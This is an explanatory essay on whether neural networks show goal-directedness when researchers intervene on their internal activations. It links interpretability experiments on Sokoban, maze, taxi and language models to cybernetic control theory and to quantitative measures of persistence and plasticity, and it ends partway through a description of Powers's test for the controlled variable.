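# Goal-directedness in neural networks and persistence under internal intervention

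## What it means to disturb a network from the inside

An internal intervention on a neural network is a deliberate change to the numbers the network computes while it runs. The input and the weights, which are the fixed numbers learned in training, stay the same. Researchers mostly make such changes to find out what each part of a network does. Sometimes the network still produces its usual result by computing it another way, which bears on the old question of what it takes for a machine to have a goal.

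*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player walks around a grid and pushes four boxes onto four marked squares. The experimenters made 200 levels in which a short path and a long path lead to the boxes. Without intervention, the network takes the short path. The experimenters edited its internal activity during play. At the internal positions that correspond to squares on the short path, they added the pattern that normally goes with never stepping on a square. At the position for the first square of the long path, they added the pattern for stepping onto it. The board was unchanged and the short path was still open, but the network took the long path and solved the level. It did this 98.8% of the time when the edit was made in the last of its three layers.

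The agent therefore reached the same result by a different route. This raises the question of whether it was directed toward that result in the sense of classical cybernetics, where a goal is a state that a system keeps approaching because negative feedback corrects its errors.

It's hard to answer with a simple yes, because the experimenters both knocked the agent off the short path and nudged it onto the long one. The nudge stopped once the agent stepped onto the long path, and the agent then finished the path and did all the box pushing on its own. That is still a good deal, but the agent does the same in every level it plays.

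### Layers, activations and the running sum

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic operations arranged in layers. Its input, such as a game board or a sentence, is encoded as numbers. Each layer computes new numbers from those it receives and passes them to the next layer, and the last layer's numbers determine the output, such as a move or a word. The numbers in between are called activations. They vary with the input, whereas the weights, which determine what each layer does with its input, stay fixed after training. One run through the network from input to output is called a forward pass.

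Language models have two further features that matter here, and Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, describe both for readers without a technical background. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. (Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, one of Meta's models, needs four of them for "Colosseum".) Each token becomes a long list of numbers, and the layers then refine that list. Researchers call it the residual stream, which is an unhelpful name for a running sum. Each layer reads the current total, computes something from it and adds the result. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of ways to intervene on language models, give the full equations. In essence they come to

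new total = old total + f(old total),

where f stands for whatever the layer computes. Part of that computation, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens, and the other part works on one token at a time. A layer has no way to erase what an earlier layer put in, except by adding the opposite. The same goes for anything that an experimenter puts in: every later layer reads a total that includes it.

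The other feature is that the model writes one token per forward pass. After the last layer, it turns the total into a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, and picks a token. It then adds that token to the end of the text and runs the whole computation again. A 300-token answer takes 300 forward passes, each of which uses only the weights and the text so far.

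Game-playing agents produce moves in much the same way, and some also have a memory. Each layer of the Sokoban agent keeps 32 numbers for every square of the grid from one move to the next, so Bush and colleagues could target their edit at individual squares.

### Steering, ablation and patching

A toy agent stands at a fork in a corridor, with its target to the left. Halfway through the forward pass, its activation is a pair of numbers, (3, 1). The remaining layers send the agent left if the first number is larger and right if the second is. Here is what the usual interventions do to this agent.

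| Intervention | What changes | New activation | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | (3, 1) | left |
| Steering, strength 2 | add 2 × (−1, 1) | (1, 3) | right |
| Steering, strength 0.5 | add 0.5 × (−1, 1) | (2.5, 1.5) | left |
| Ablation to zero | first number becomes 0 | (0, 1) | right |
| Ablation to the average | first number becomes 2, its average over many forks | (2, 1) | left |
| Patching | first number becomes 0.5, copied from a run with the target on the right | (0.5, 1) | right |

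Activation steering adds a chosen direction, multiplied by a strength, to a network's activations. The direction often comes from comparing two runs. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) recorded a network's activations in the same maze with and without cheese, and used the difference as a "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector made the network much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect on cheese-seeking.

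Ablation removes a component's contribution to see what depends on it. The contribution can be set to zero, which is the obvious choice, or to its average value. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning inside a network. The choice can matter, as in the toy example, where ablation to zero turns the agent round and ablation to the average leaves it on course.

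Activation patching is more selective than ablation. Ablating an activation removes all the information it carried. When a model reads "The Colosseum is in", that may include that the text is English, that it makes a factual statement, and which landmark it names. If the experimenter instead copies in activations from a run on "The Louvre is in", only the landmark differs. Lincroft and colleagues give a similar example with the Eiffel Tower, in which the patch changes the model's prediction for the Colosseum from "Rome" to "Paris".

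Experimenters usually hope an edit will break the behaviour, because that shows what the behaviour depends on. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) took a Sokoban network of the same design and zeroed what 59 of its channels (grid-shaped slices of the activations) had stored from earlier moves. The solve rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to 37 other channels lowered it by only 10.5%, so the 59 evidently hold much of what the network needs for long plans. Experiments on persistence look for the opposite result, where the network still reaches its target after the edit. That result is harder to interpret, because editing something irrelevant also produces it.

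### Disturbances from outside

An experimenter can also leave the network alone and disturb its surroundings. Bush and colleagues also did this, dropping a wall across the obvious route for a box shortly after a level began. In the examples they show, the plan they read off the agent's activations shifted to a route around the wall.

*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) examines a network that other researchers had trained on simulated taxi rides through Manhattan. Given an origin, a destination and the turns so far, the network outputs the next turn. In one test, the experimenters replaced three out of four of its choices with the legal turn it rated least likely, and stopped interfering only when it had just enough moves left to arrive. On about a quarter of these rides, the network eventually produced a turn that no street allowed. The counterpart for a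 language model would be changing the prompt or writing an off-topic opening into its answer.

All these disturbances show up in the input. The wall is on the board and the forced turns are in the list of turns, so the network receives accurate information about its new situation, and finding another way to the target is part of its usual task. An internal intervention leaves the input unchanged but alters the activations so that they no longer match it. If the network still reaches the target, any correction must come from something the edit did not disable, such as a later layer or the next forward pass.

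An internal disturbance soon becomes an external one also, because it changes the network's outputs, which affect its later inputs. If steering makes a language model write an off-topic sentence, that sentence becomes part of the input to the next forward pass. If an edit pushes an agent into another corridor, the board now shows it in that corridor. Any recovery may then be entirely a response to the changed input, without any internal check on the edit.

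### Three kinds of target

Experimenters also differ in what they take the target to be, and "it reached the target anyway" changes its meaning accordingly.

In the Colosseum example, the target is the probability of "Rome" as the next token. Suppose an experimenter ablates a component that normally raises this probability, and the probability stays high. Other parts of the network have compensated within a single forward pass, without a second attempt or a detour. The "route" here is a path through the network's arithmetic.

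The target can also be the content of an answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain various things while steering them, at every token, toward an unrelated subject. In one run, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate a probability while steering it toward body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying, wrote that it had made a mistake, and went on to a mostly relevant explanation with the steering still on. Another language model, acting as judge, scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75. Llama-3.3-70B explicitly restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of its steered responses, and there were no restarts in 7,892 trials without steering. Here, reaching the target despite the intervention takes many forward passes and can include a real mistake followed by a real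 correction. But deciding whether the answer is on target requires a judge, and the question remained in the model's input throughout.

For the taxi network, the target is a state of an environment: the taxi is at its destination. A program can check this without a judge, and separately from the route. Beckmann and colleagues found a direction in the activations that controls how much the taxi wanders. Steering one way along it cut the average length of successful rides from 3.72 to 1.26 times the shortest path, while the share of rides that ended at the destination fell only from 94.7% to 88.6%. It's a stretch to call this steering a disturbance, since it made the routes better. Steering the other way was much more damaging, and at one setting only 41.7% of rides ended where they should. When the researchers removed the part of the activations that encodes the direction of the destination,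 arrivals on the longest rides fell from 94% to 23%, although nearly every turn remained legal. Removing a random part of the same size left arrivals at 94%. The same network keeps arriving under some interventions and fails under others, so saying that it "persists" means little without naming the intervention.

An environment can also make it impossible for a network to reach its target by another route. Mini and colleagues could often send a network to a different part of a maze by setting a single activation out of 32,768 to a high value. This is good evidence about how to change a target, but it can't show a network reaching its old target by another corridor, because the mazes contain no loops and only one direct path joins any two squares.

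### Explanations that compete with goal pursuit

If an experiment avoids that problem and the network still reaches the same outcome by a new route, goal pursuit would explain the result, but so might several more mundane mechanisms.

A network's behavior can survive an intervention because the network has spare capacity. Suppose the toy agent has a third number that duplicates the first, as in (3, 1, 3), and goes left if either copy is larger than the second number. If we set the first copy to zero, the agent still goes left, though nothing has detected or corrected an error. Heimersheim and Nanda compare such arrangements to an OR gate, a circuit in which either of two inputs is enough.

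A language model may also recover just by continuing the visible text. A model trained on human writing tends to follow on-topic sentences with more of the same, and may well follow an obvious blunder with an apology, whether or not anything inside it tracks the question. McKenzie and colleagues tested for this and found that it accounts for part of the recovery.

The intervention may also barely have disturbed the network, like the steering at strength 0.5 in the table. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a language model that chooses moves in a grid world. They patched in activations from a grid where the agent or the goal stood elsewhere, so that a different move was correct. Patching one layer at a time never changed the chosen move in 456 runs, but patching all the layers at once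 always did. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the relevant information is spread over many layers, so a patch to one layer was too narrow to matter. This explanation is more likely than the model having resisted the single-layer patches.

An agent can also reach the target by chance, since a wrong turn in a small maze may happen to lead to the right square. Bush and colleagues repeated their edit with random patterns of similar size. In the layer where the original edit had succeeded 98.8% of the time, the agent now solved the level by the long path 27.8% of the time. That figure is an average over five random patterns with a standard deviation of 37.9 points, so at least one of the five must have worked on more than half of the levels. This experiment controls for the content of the edit, but it doesn't provide a chance baseline. A chance baseline would measure how often a system with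 no tendency toward the target reaches it, and an agent with random numbers added to its activations has still been trained on 250 million moves of Sokoban.

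## Control by error: the cybernetic account

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but according to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as action that narrows the gap between the present state and an intended one, such as shells exploding where the aircraft is. Wiener and Bigelow developed the idea with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth in a seven-page paper with no equations. The paper became a founding document of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals.

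### Which behaviour counts as purposeful

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, define behaviour as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings, and then narrow this class step by step. They first distinguish active behaviour, where the object itself supplies the energy, from passive behaviour, where the energy comes from elsewhere, as with a thrown object or a soaring bird.

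"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls active behaviour purposeful if it may be interpreted as directed to a goal, and random otherwise. A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with something else. A torpedo that seeks its target is purposeful in this sense, but a clock isn't, even though people build clocks for a purpose, because its hands aren't heading for any particular final position. The paper admits that "may be interpreted" is vague, but treats the concept of purpose as too useful to drop.

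The paper then divides purposeful behaviour by whether signals from the goal modify it along the way. A snake aims its strike at a frog, but the strike is so fast that nerve impulses from the snake's eyes would probably not reach its muscles in time to change the movement. The torpedo keeps receiving signals from its target and turning in response. The paper isn't quite consistent here, since it also says that all purposeful behaviour may require negative feedback, which would include the snake's. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, suggests resolving this by noting that a signal from the frog starts the strike, whereas signals from the target guide the torpedo throughout.

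Feedback behaviour can be predictive or non-predictive. An amoeba just follows the source it reacts to. A cat chasing a mouse runs toward where the mouse will be. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires second-order prediction, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the stone and the target.

Rosenblueth and colleagues reserve the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour that runs on feedback. The word had a bad name because it suggested that a future event, the goal, causes the actions that lead to it. In their sense, behaviour is teleological if it is controlled by the difference between the object's state at a given time and the final state that counts as its purpose. This difference, the error, exists in the present, so no future event has to act as a cause. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of control devices, describes the result as a circle of present causes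 and present effects.

### The arithmetic of a controller

The float in a toilet tank is a familiar case. When the water level falls, the float falls with it and opens a valve. The water then rises, lifts the float and closes the valve again. A simple controller of this general kind needs only two equations:

y = u + d

u = k(r − y)

Here y is the output, such as the water level, and r is the reference, the level it should have. The controller's action is u, and d is a disturbance from outside. The gain, k, says how strongly the controller reacts to the error r − y. Putting the second equation into the first and solving for y gives

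y = (kr + d) / (1 + k).

With a reference of 100, a gain of 9 and no disturbance, a controller's output is 900/10 = 90. A disturbance of 10 raises the output only to 910/10 = 91, because the action drops from 90 to 81 and cancels the other 9. If the action had stayed at 90, the output would have risen by the full 10.

The output never quite reaches 100, because this controller acts only while some error remains. A higher gain brings the output closer to 100 and also protects it against faults in the controller itself. *The Engineering of Purpose* recounts how Harold Black, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, used this in 1927 to design telephone amplifiers for undersea cables. Vacuum tubes lose amplification as they age, and nobody could replace them on the ocean floor. Black built in far more amplification than the cable needed and gave up most of it through negative feedback. In the equations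 above, a controller with a gain of 999 holds the output at 99.9, and losing half that gain lowers the output only to 99.8. So feedback can keep a result steady despite internal damage as well as outside disturbance.

Timing also matters. Suppose the controller alternates between measuring the output and setting its action by the formula. When the disturbance arrives, the output jumps from 90 to 100. The error is now zero, so the formula gives an action of zero and the output falls to 10. The next action is 810, which sends the output to 820, and the following one sends it to −6,470. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe such runaway swings in words and compare them to the movements of patients with a diseased cerebellum. When such a patient carries a glass of water to the mouth, the hand swings more and more widely until the water spills.

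Smaller adjustments solve this problem. If the controller moves its action only a twentieth of the way toward the formula's value at each step, the output goes from 100 to 95.5, 93.25 and 92.1, and eventually settles at 91. An experimenter who looked only at the first number would see the full disturbance and no sign of control.

### Where the disturbance enters

So far the disturbance has been added to the output. An experimenter with access to the controller's internals can also add it at other points, with very different results. The table shows the effect of adding 10 at various points in the same controller, with a gain of 9 and a reference of 100.

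| Where the 10 goes in | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 90 | none |
| The output | 91 | +1 |
| The action, after the gain | 91 | +1 |
| The reference | 99 | +9 |
| The controller's reading of the output | 81 | −9 |

Feedback reduces the effect of a disturbance that enters after the controller has subtracted the output from the reference. If the disturbance changes the subtraction itself, feedback passes almost all of it on to the output. For example, turning up the dial on a thermostat makes the room warmer, even though the thermostat still works as well as before.

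In the last row, the controller's reading is the true output plus 10. The loop holds this reading steady, so it stands at 91, close to where it was, while the true output has fallen by 9. In *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, Yin similarly regards living things as collections of feedback systems that control their perceptual inputs.

In experiments on neural networks, a failure to persist is weak evidence against goal pursuit, because an edit that changes the network's reference, or its record of the current state, should make even a perfect controller steer toward the wrong state. Recovery is more informative, although mundane explanations, such as spare capacity, could also account for it.

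### The closed box and the motor cortex

No one could fill in that table using the method of the 1943 paper, which examines an object's output and how this relates to its input, and leaves out "the specific structure and the instrinsic organization of the object" (the misspelling is in the original). Rosenblueth and colleagues do this on principle, because machines and animals differ greatly inside, and ignoring those differences lets one classification serve for both. They say that internal structure limits how complex an object's predictions can be, but they leave it to a separate kind of study.

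Internal intervention fits badly into this scheme. Rosenblueth and colleagues define an input as any event external to the object that modifies it in any manner. An experimenter is external to the network, so an edit to its activations could just about count as an input. But then edits to the reference and edits to the action are both inputs, and the scheme doesn't distinguish them, even though the difference determines whether the output moves by 9 or by 1.

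The same paper nevertheless discusses an internal intervention. It argues that when people decide to drink from a glass, they select a purpose, not a set of muscle contractions, and the movements follow automatically. An experimenter who stimulates the motor regions of the cortex doesn't reproduce this, but sets off an output pathway and "does not trip a purpose". In terms of the controller, the stimulation adds something to the action, while choosing to drink sets the reference.

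Activation steering can resemble either motor cortex stimulation or a changed reference. In the toy agent at the fork, adding (−1, 1) just before the final comparison only sends the agent right, as in the motor cortex case. Mini and colleagues could send a network to another part of a maze by changing a single activation, which looks more like a changed reference because one number can't specify a series of turns. Varying the circumstances, such as the starting point, distinguishes the two. The edit has reached something like a purpose if the network finds a new route to the same new destination, but only an output pathway if the network makes the same movement wherever it starts.

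Steering a language model toward an unrelated subject is harder to classify. Unlike a muscle twitch, the added direction doesn't determine the specific output, in this case particular words. But in the basic form of the method, the direction is added at the same strength whether or not the text has reached the new subject, so it doesn't itself contain an error signal. Some later layers may use it as information about what the text should be about, while others may only convert it into higher scores for certain words. Most steering of this kind probably has both effects to some degree.

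### The dispute of 1950

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) argued that the definitions were far too broad. He pointed out that a static object "behaves" by the 1943 definition if the things around it move. He also complained that the 1943 paper never defines "correlation", which ordinarily means only that two things are mutually related. Nahas relates two of his counterexamples, a roulette wheel to which someone adds a weight and a clock that happens to break down at midnight on the first of January. Each now reaches a definite final condition, so by the definitions each should have acquired a purpose.

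Rosenblueth and Wiener, two of the three original authors, replied the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. They remarked that Taylor seemed to "emphatically object" to nearly everything in their original paper. They more or less accepted the consequence for the roulette wheel. Nahas reports that they revised the classification to include passive purposeful behaviour, with the weighted roulette and the compass needle as examples.

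They still treated the object as a closed box, and insisted that purpose must be recognizable from the act, without any study of the object's structure. They imagined a car following a man along a road in order to run him down, and asked what important difference it would make to the analysis if mechanical sense organs and controls guided the car instead of a human driver. An onlooker would have the same evidence in both cases, because the car would turn whenever the man did.

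In his rejoinder, Taylor granted that this had cleared up some of the difficulties, then offered his own account. On this account, purposeful behaviour involves a desire for something and a belief that the behaviour will help bring it about. The belief can be tacit. A man whose chair collapses under him believed that it would hold, even if he never thought about it. Taylor also doubted that anyone can say what a machine's goal is without implicitly relying on people's purposes, since almost any state in which a process ends could be called its goal.

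This last objection matters most for experiments on networks, where the experimenter also chooses what to call the target. Control by error gives a partial answer. It defines the goal as the state from which departures provoke an opposing action, rather than the state where the process stops. If someone moves the hands of the broken clock to three, they stay there, so midnight was never its goal. If the man in the road jumps aside, the car swerves after him, so by this test he is its target. The compass needle is a harder case, because it swings back when someone pushes it, as a marble rolls back to the bottom of a bowl.

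Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, observed that critics of the cybernetic view mainly attacked its closed-box method and its choice of the word "teleological", and that both sides accepted the concept of feedback on more or less intuitive grounds. Falk (1981) defended the cybernetic view in *Purpose, Feedback, and Evolution*, arguing against Taylor that negative feedback explains what purposiveness is and that evolution explains how naturally adapted feedback systems came to exist.

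### Searching for something that isn't there

The 1943 wording faces a more serious objection. If signals from the goal must direct the behaviour, the goal has to exist, but people look for things that don't exist. The philosopher Israel Scheffler pressed this problem of the missing goal-object against the cybernetic account in 1959, though the problem is older than cybernetics. Nahas finds it in the work of the Harvard philosopher Ralph Barton Perry, who in 1918 considered someone hunting for a pin. The hunter isn't after any particular pin and can keep looking even if there is no pin in the room. The hunt is still plainly directed at finding a pin, even though no pin is sending signals.

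The cybernetic account puts a stand-in for the goal inside the system. This is the reference signal r, a number that the controller holds. A thermostat set to 20 degrees will run a weak heater all night in a freezing shed, even though the shed never reaches that temperature. Control engineers draw the comparison as a separate component, the comparator, which subtracts the sensed output from r. It appears in the diagram of a generic control system that Powers (1989) reproduces in *Living Control Systems*. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* makes the corresponding point about people looking for their car keys, who are guided by past experience and not by the future event of finding the keys.

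The pin-hunter can therefore have an error signal even when there is no pin. Something in the hunter registers that nothing seen so far matches the stand-in for the pin, and the hunt goes on until something does. But this explanation gives up the closed-box approach, because nobody can observe a stand-in from inputs and outputs alone, so the observer has to infer the purpose. Perry's account has the same problem, since he attributed the purpose of the hunt to an inner "propensity" and never made it very clear what a propensity was.

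This drawback seems acceptable for neural networks, because researchers can inspect their internals. With language models they also have no alternative, because the answer to a question doesn't exist until the model has written it, so it can't be a source of signals during the writing. A missing goal-object, which seemed unusual for torpedoes, is therefore normal for language models. If a language model controls its answer by error, the reference must come from the question in its input or from something the network has computed from that question.

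### Where a network could have a loop

Control by error needs a feedback loop, and a single forward pass doesn't contain one. The computation runs in one direction, so no layer gets feedback on the effects of its own output. In the classification from "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943), a forward pass belongs with a snake's strike, because both are directed by the initial input and can't be changed by anything that happens in the surroundings after they start.

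The running sum in a language model slightly resembles the gentle controller above, which also adds a correction to the old value at each step. When a later layer cancels part of an edit, it performs one form of self-repair. But each layer has its own weights and acts once. A series of layers could imitate a few turns of a loop if each made a suitable correction. We can't tell from the formula alone whether a real network does this, because it depends on the network's weights.

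Feedback loops appear once a network runs more than one forward pass. They can close through the network's memory, the text it generates or an environment.

The Sokoban agent's memory, which carries over from one move to the next, is the most internal kind of loop. An error signal in this loop would be an activation that reflects a mismatch between the stored plan and the board and changes the plan to reduce it. Memory alone is not evidence of such a signal. A stored number may stay unchanged from move to move, in which case the loop will preserve any edit an experimenter makes to it. The loop may even amplify the edit, which would be positive feedback.

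A language model's main feedback loop runs through its text. At each new token, attention can bring together the question and the answer so far. The question could serve as the reference and the answer as the output, with steering as the disturbance. An error signal would be an activation that grows as the answer drifts away from the question and makes the next tokens more likely to lead back to it. The target would have to be a range of acceptable answers, since no particular wording is required. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness* describes a goal as a state and says the system suppresses deviations from it, but it also allows the goal to be a set of acceptable states, such as a body temperature between 35 and 40 degrees.

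In this loop, the model can't take back a token, so it can only correct a bad sentence by adding a better one. If the steering stays on, it acts as a constant disturbance, so even a real controller of the simple kind above should end up near its target and not exactly on it. The scores from McKenzie and colleagues' judge measure how far an answer is from the question, but they aren't an error signal in the cybernetic sense, because the model never receives them. To correct itself, the model would need some internal mechanism that detects the drift and acts on it.

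The third loop runs through an environment, and is the one Wiener and his colleagues had in mind. In Sokoban, the error could be the distance between the boxes and the marked squares, or something more useful, such as the number of pushes still to make. The taxi network is given no view of the streets, so its environment is in effect a text. The direction of the destination is still a good candidate for part of an error signal, because it depends on both where the taxi is and where it should be. When Beckmann and colleagues removed it, most of the longest rides failed.

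An agent with a memory that acts in an environment has two feedback loops, one through its memory and one through the environment, and its behaviour may not reveal which loop corrected an error. After the edit by Bush and colleagues pushed the Sokoban agent onto the long path, the agent may have finished that path because its stored activations now held a plan for it, or simply because the board showed the agent already there.

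## Measuring persistence and plasticity

An experimenter needs to know whether a system tends toward its target, and how strongly, before asking which loop corrects an error. The 1943 paper offers no way to measure this tendency. In the following decades, philosophers described two signs of it, persistence and plasticity, and in 2020 two researchers at Duke University quantified both.

### What the philosophers looked for

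*Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (Lee and McShea, 2020) summarises the views of Gerd Sommerhoff and R. B. Braithwaite, who defined goal-directedness by behaviour alone. Sommerhoff (1950) required flexibility, meaning that the system modifies its behaviour with respect to the target to attain it. Braithwaite (1953) required plasticity, meaning that the system moves toward the goal under a variety of circumstances.

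Ernest Nagel looked at how a system's parts produce such behaviour. He discussed teleological explanation in the biology chapter of *The Structure of Science* (1961) and again in *Goal-Directed Processes in Biology* (1977). On his account, a contingency changes some parts of the system, and other parts then change in ways that compensate. For example, when a target ship moves, its sound reaches a homing torpedo from a new angle, and the torpedo's parts respond to one another until the rudder has turned it back toward the ship. Nagel also required some independence among the parts, which is meant to exclude cases such as a marble rolling in a bowl.

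*The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology* (Kodaj, 2023) combines Braithwaite's plasticity with Nagel's persistence and illustrates them with a rat in a maze that has food at its centre. The rat's behaviour is plastic if it gets to the food from many different entrances, and persistent if it finds another way when someone blocks a passage. A rat that reaches the food from only one entrance, and scratches its ear at all the others, isn't directed at feeding. Plasticity and persistence overlap somewhat, since a rat that makes a detour also reaches the food by a second route.

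### Persistence as a number

Lee and McShea define persistence as how much more likely than chance a system is to move toward the goal after a disturbance. The obvious measure is the share of its moves that bring it closer, G/N, where G is the number of good moves and N the number of all moves. But a system that moves at random also gets closer some of the time. If R is the share of good moves that chance alone would produce, then persistence is

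P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R).

The numerator is the excess over chance, and the denominator is the largest possible excess. A random mover therefore scores about 0, and a system that always approaches the goal scores 1. Lee and McShea attribute negative scores to chance, at least where the goal attracts the system.

Suppose a system makes 28 good moves out of 40, so G/N is 0.7. If R is 0.5, P is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If the walls of the enclosure raise R to 0.65, P is only 0.05/0.35, or about 0.14. The system makes the same moves in both cases, but in the second the walls account for most of its apparent persistence.

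R can vary from place to place within one environment. Lee and McShea show this with a particle that moves one step at a time along the lines of a 6 × 6 grid. At one point in the open, only one of the particle's four possible moves leads closer to the goal, so R is 0.25. At another, two of the four do, so R is 0.5. At a point on the edge, one of three possible moves does, so R is 0.33. In a corner, every possible move leads closer, so R is 1, and P is undefined because the particle can't do anything except approach.

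The experimenter gets a single R for a region by averaging R over the moves the system made there. One move from the point with R = 0.25 and one from the edge give an average of 0.29, but one move from that point and five from the edge give about 0.32. The right baseline therefore depends on where the system spends its time.

Other influences can also distort the score, such as a magnetic field that pulls on a bacterium while it looks for food. The score also depends on what the system can sense. Lee and McShea imagine a blindfolded person searching a large field for a pizza that he can smell only from within 10 metres. Beyond that distance his persistence is zero, so averaging it with his persistence near the pizza would be misleading. They recommend dividing the field into bands and calculating P for each.

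P doesn't depend on what the disturbance was, or even on whether there was one. Lee and McShea accept this, and say that persistence can be understood as a tendency to move toward the goal from any point. This is convenient, but it loses part of Nagel's idea. A toy car that can only drive left scores a perfect 1 whenever the goal is on its left. Testing whether it corrects anything requires placing it on the other side of the goal.

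### Plasticity as a slope

Plasticity in the older sense was a yes-or-no matter: can the system reach the goal from a variety of starting points? Lee and McShea point out that on an unbounded line or plane, even a random walk gets to the goal eventually. They therefore measure how much longer the journey becomes as the starting point moves further away. For each starting distance, they take the median length of the paths to the goal. They then fit a line to these medians, and plasticity is

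Q = 1/S,

where S is the slope of the line. A system that always goes straight to the goal has paths exactly as long as its starting distances, so S and Q are both 1. If the median paths from distances of 4, 8 and 12 are 5, 10 and 15 steps long, S is 1.25 and Q is 0.8.

Their instructions call for a line through zero, which affects Q. A system that wastes 100 steps before every journey and then goes straight to the goal would take 110, 120 and 130 steps from distances of 10, 20 and 30. An unrestricted line through these points has a slope of 1, which would make the system perfectly plastic. A line through zero has a slope of about 5.3, which lowers Q to 0.19.

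Q has no counterpart to R, so it doesn't correct for walls. Lee and McShea consider such a correction conceptually straightforward but don't attempt it. In a maze, an experimenter could measure starting distance along the shortest open path, so that a winding corridor wouldn't count as a detour.

### A bacterium and a fingertip

Lee and McShea applied both measures to existing recordings of the bacterium *E. coli*. The bacteria swam in a narrow channel containing a chemical that attracts them, which was more concentrated at one end. *E. coli* alternates between swimming straight and turning in a random direction, and it swims straight for longer when the concentration is rising. Lee and McShea recorded each bacterium's position along the channel every half second and counted a move as good if it led toward the higher concentration. They divided the channel into 11 bands and set R at 0.5 throughout,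 since nothing blocked movement in either direction.

In the other demonstration, a person used one fingertip to search for a heat source hidden under a metal plate marked with a 17 × 9 grid. In each of 40 runs, he started at the centre and moved along the grid lines until he found the source. The experimenters moved the source between runs. On average, he began to feel the heat about 3.9 units from the source (one unit is roughly 2.5 centimetres). Here the edges of the plate restricted movement, so Lee and McShea calculated R separately for each band of distance.

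| Searcher and band | Good moves | All moves | R | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli*, highest concentration | 12,884 | 25,982 | 0.50 | −0.01 |
| *E. coli*, third band from there | 14,510 | 27,803 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Person, 1–2 units from the heat | 89 | 136 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Person, 3–4 units | 85 | 120 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Person, 5–6 units | 72 | 132 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Person, 16–17 units | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

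The bacteria's persistence was around 0.04 in most bands, so about 52% of their moves were good. This bias is small, but each of these bands contains more than 23,000 moves, so the standard error would be about 0.006 if the moves were independent. They aren't quite independent, because one straight run can cover several moves, but the bias is similar across most bands. Lee and McShea attribute the different values at the two ends of the channel, about 0 and 0.16, to how they filtered the data.

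The person's perfect score at 16–17 units is based on only two moves, too few to be meaningful. Between 5 and 12 units from the source, he usually couldn't feel any heat, yet his persistence ranged from 0.09 to 0.26. Lee and McShea explain that he could see the edges of the plate and tended to turn away from them toward places he hadn't tried. A sensible search therefore beats a random one even when the searcher has no information about where the goal is. An R that accounts only for physically possible moves is too low in such cases.

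For plasticity, Lee and McShea drew an arbitrary finishing line across the channel and measured the paths of the bacteria that crossed it. The slope was 1.40, which gives a Q of 0.71. With a finishing line further up the channel, the slope was 1.99 and Q was 0.50. The person's slope was 5.67, so his Q was 0.18. His score was low partly because Lee and McShea measured his starting distance in a straight line but his path in steps along the grid. A source three units across and four up is five units away in a straight line, but even a perfect searcher needs seven steps to reach it.

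### Degrees and parts

The first of Lee and McShea's two conclusions is that goal-directedness comes in degrees, since the scores vary continuously with the circumstances. Babcock and McShea later made a similar claim about agency in *Agency as Internal Control* (2024), linking its degree to the number and depth of the layers of control inside an agent.

The second conclusion is that goal-directedness has at least two partly independent parts. The bacteria had low persistence and high plasticity, and the person had the reverse. Lee and McShea also describe two imaginary people with the same goal. One nearly always moves toward it, but in fine zigzags that make very little progress. The other mostly makes small random movements and occasionally dashes straight for the goal.

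The imaginary people are better evidence for this than the bacteria. If a walker on a line takes equal, independent steps, each with probability p of being good, its persistence P is 2p − 1. It needs d/P steps on average to cover a distance d, so Q, calculated with averages instead of medians, equals P. A walker with the bacteria's persistence of 0.04 would therefore travel 25 times its starting distance on average, compared with 1.4 times for the bacteria. This gap is probably too large to be explained by the fact that real bacteria don't take equal, independent steps, or that a median is less sensitive than an average to very long paths. A more likely reason is that Lee and McShea could include only the bacteria that reached the finish line during the recording, which would have excluded most of those with long paths. They acknowledge this selection but doubt that it biases the slope.

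They warn that the two scores aren't enough to determine whether a system is goal-directed, and they propose no cut-off. They put little weight on the difference between the bacteria's scores and the person's, because the two tasks had so little in common. The scores are more useful for comparing similar systems in the same setting, or one system under different conditions, such as a network with and without an edit.

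### Powers's test for the controlled variable

An experimenter has to know the goal before calculating P or Q. William T. Powers, who applied control theory to psychology, devised a test to identify it. *The Nature of Robots* (Powers, 1979) explains the test using the example of a statue.

The experimenter begins by guessing a variable that something might be controlling, such as the statue's tilt. She predicts how far a push would tilt the statue if nothing resisted, then pushes it with various strengths and from different directions. If it tilts about as far as she predicted, she has found no control system and the test ends.

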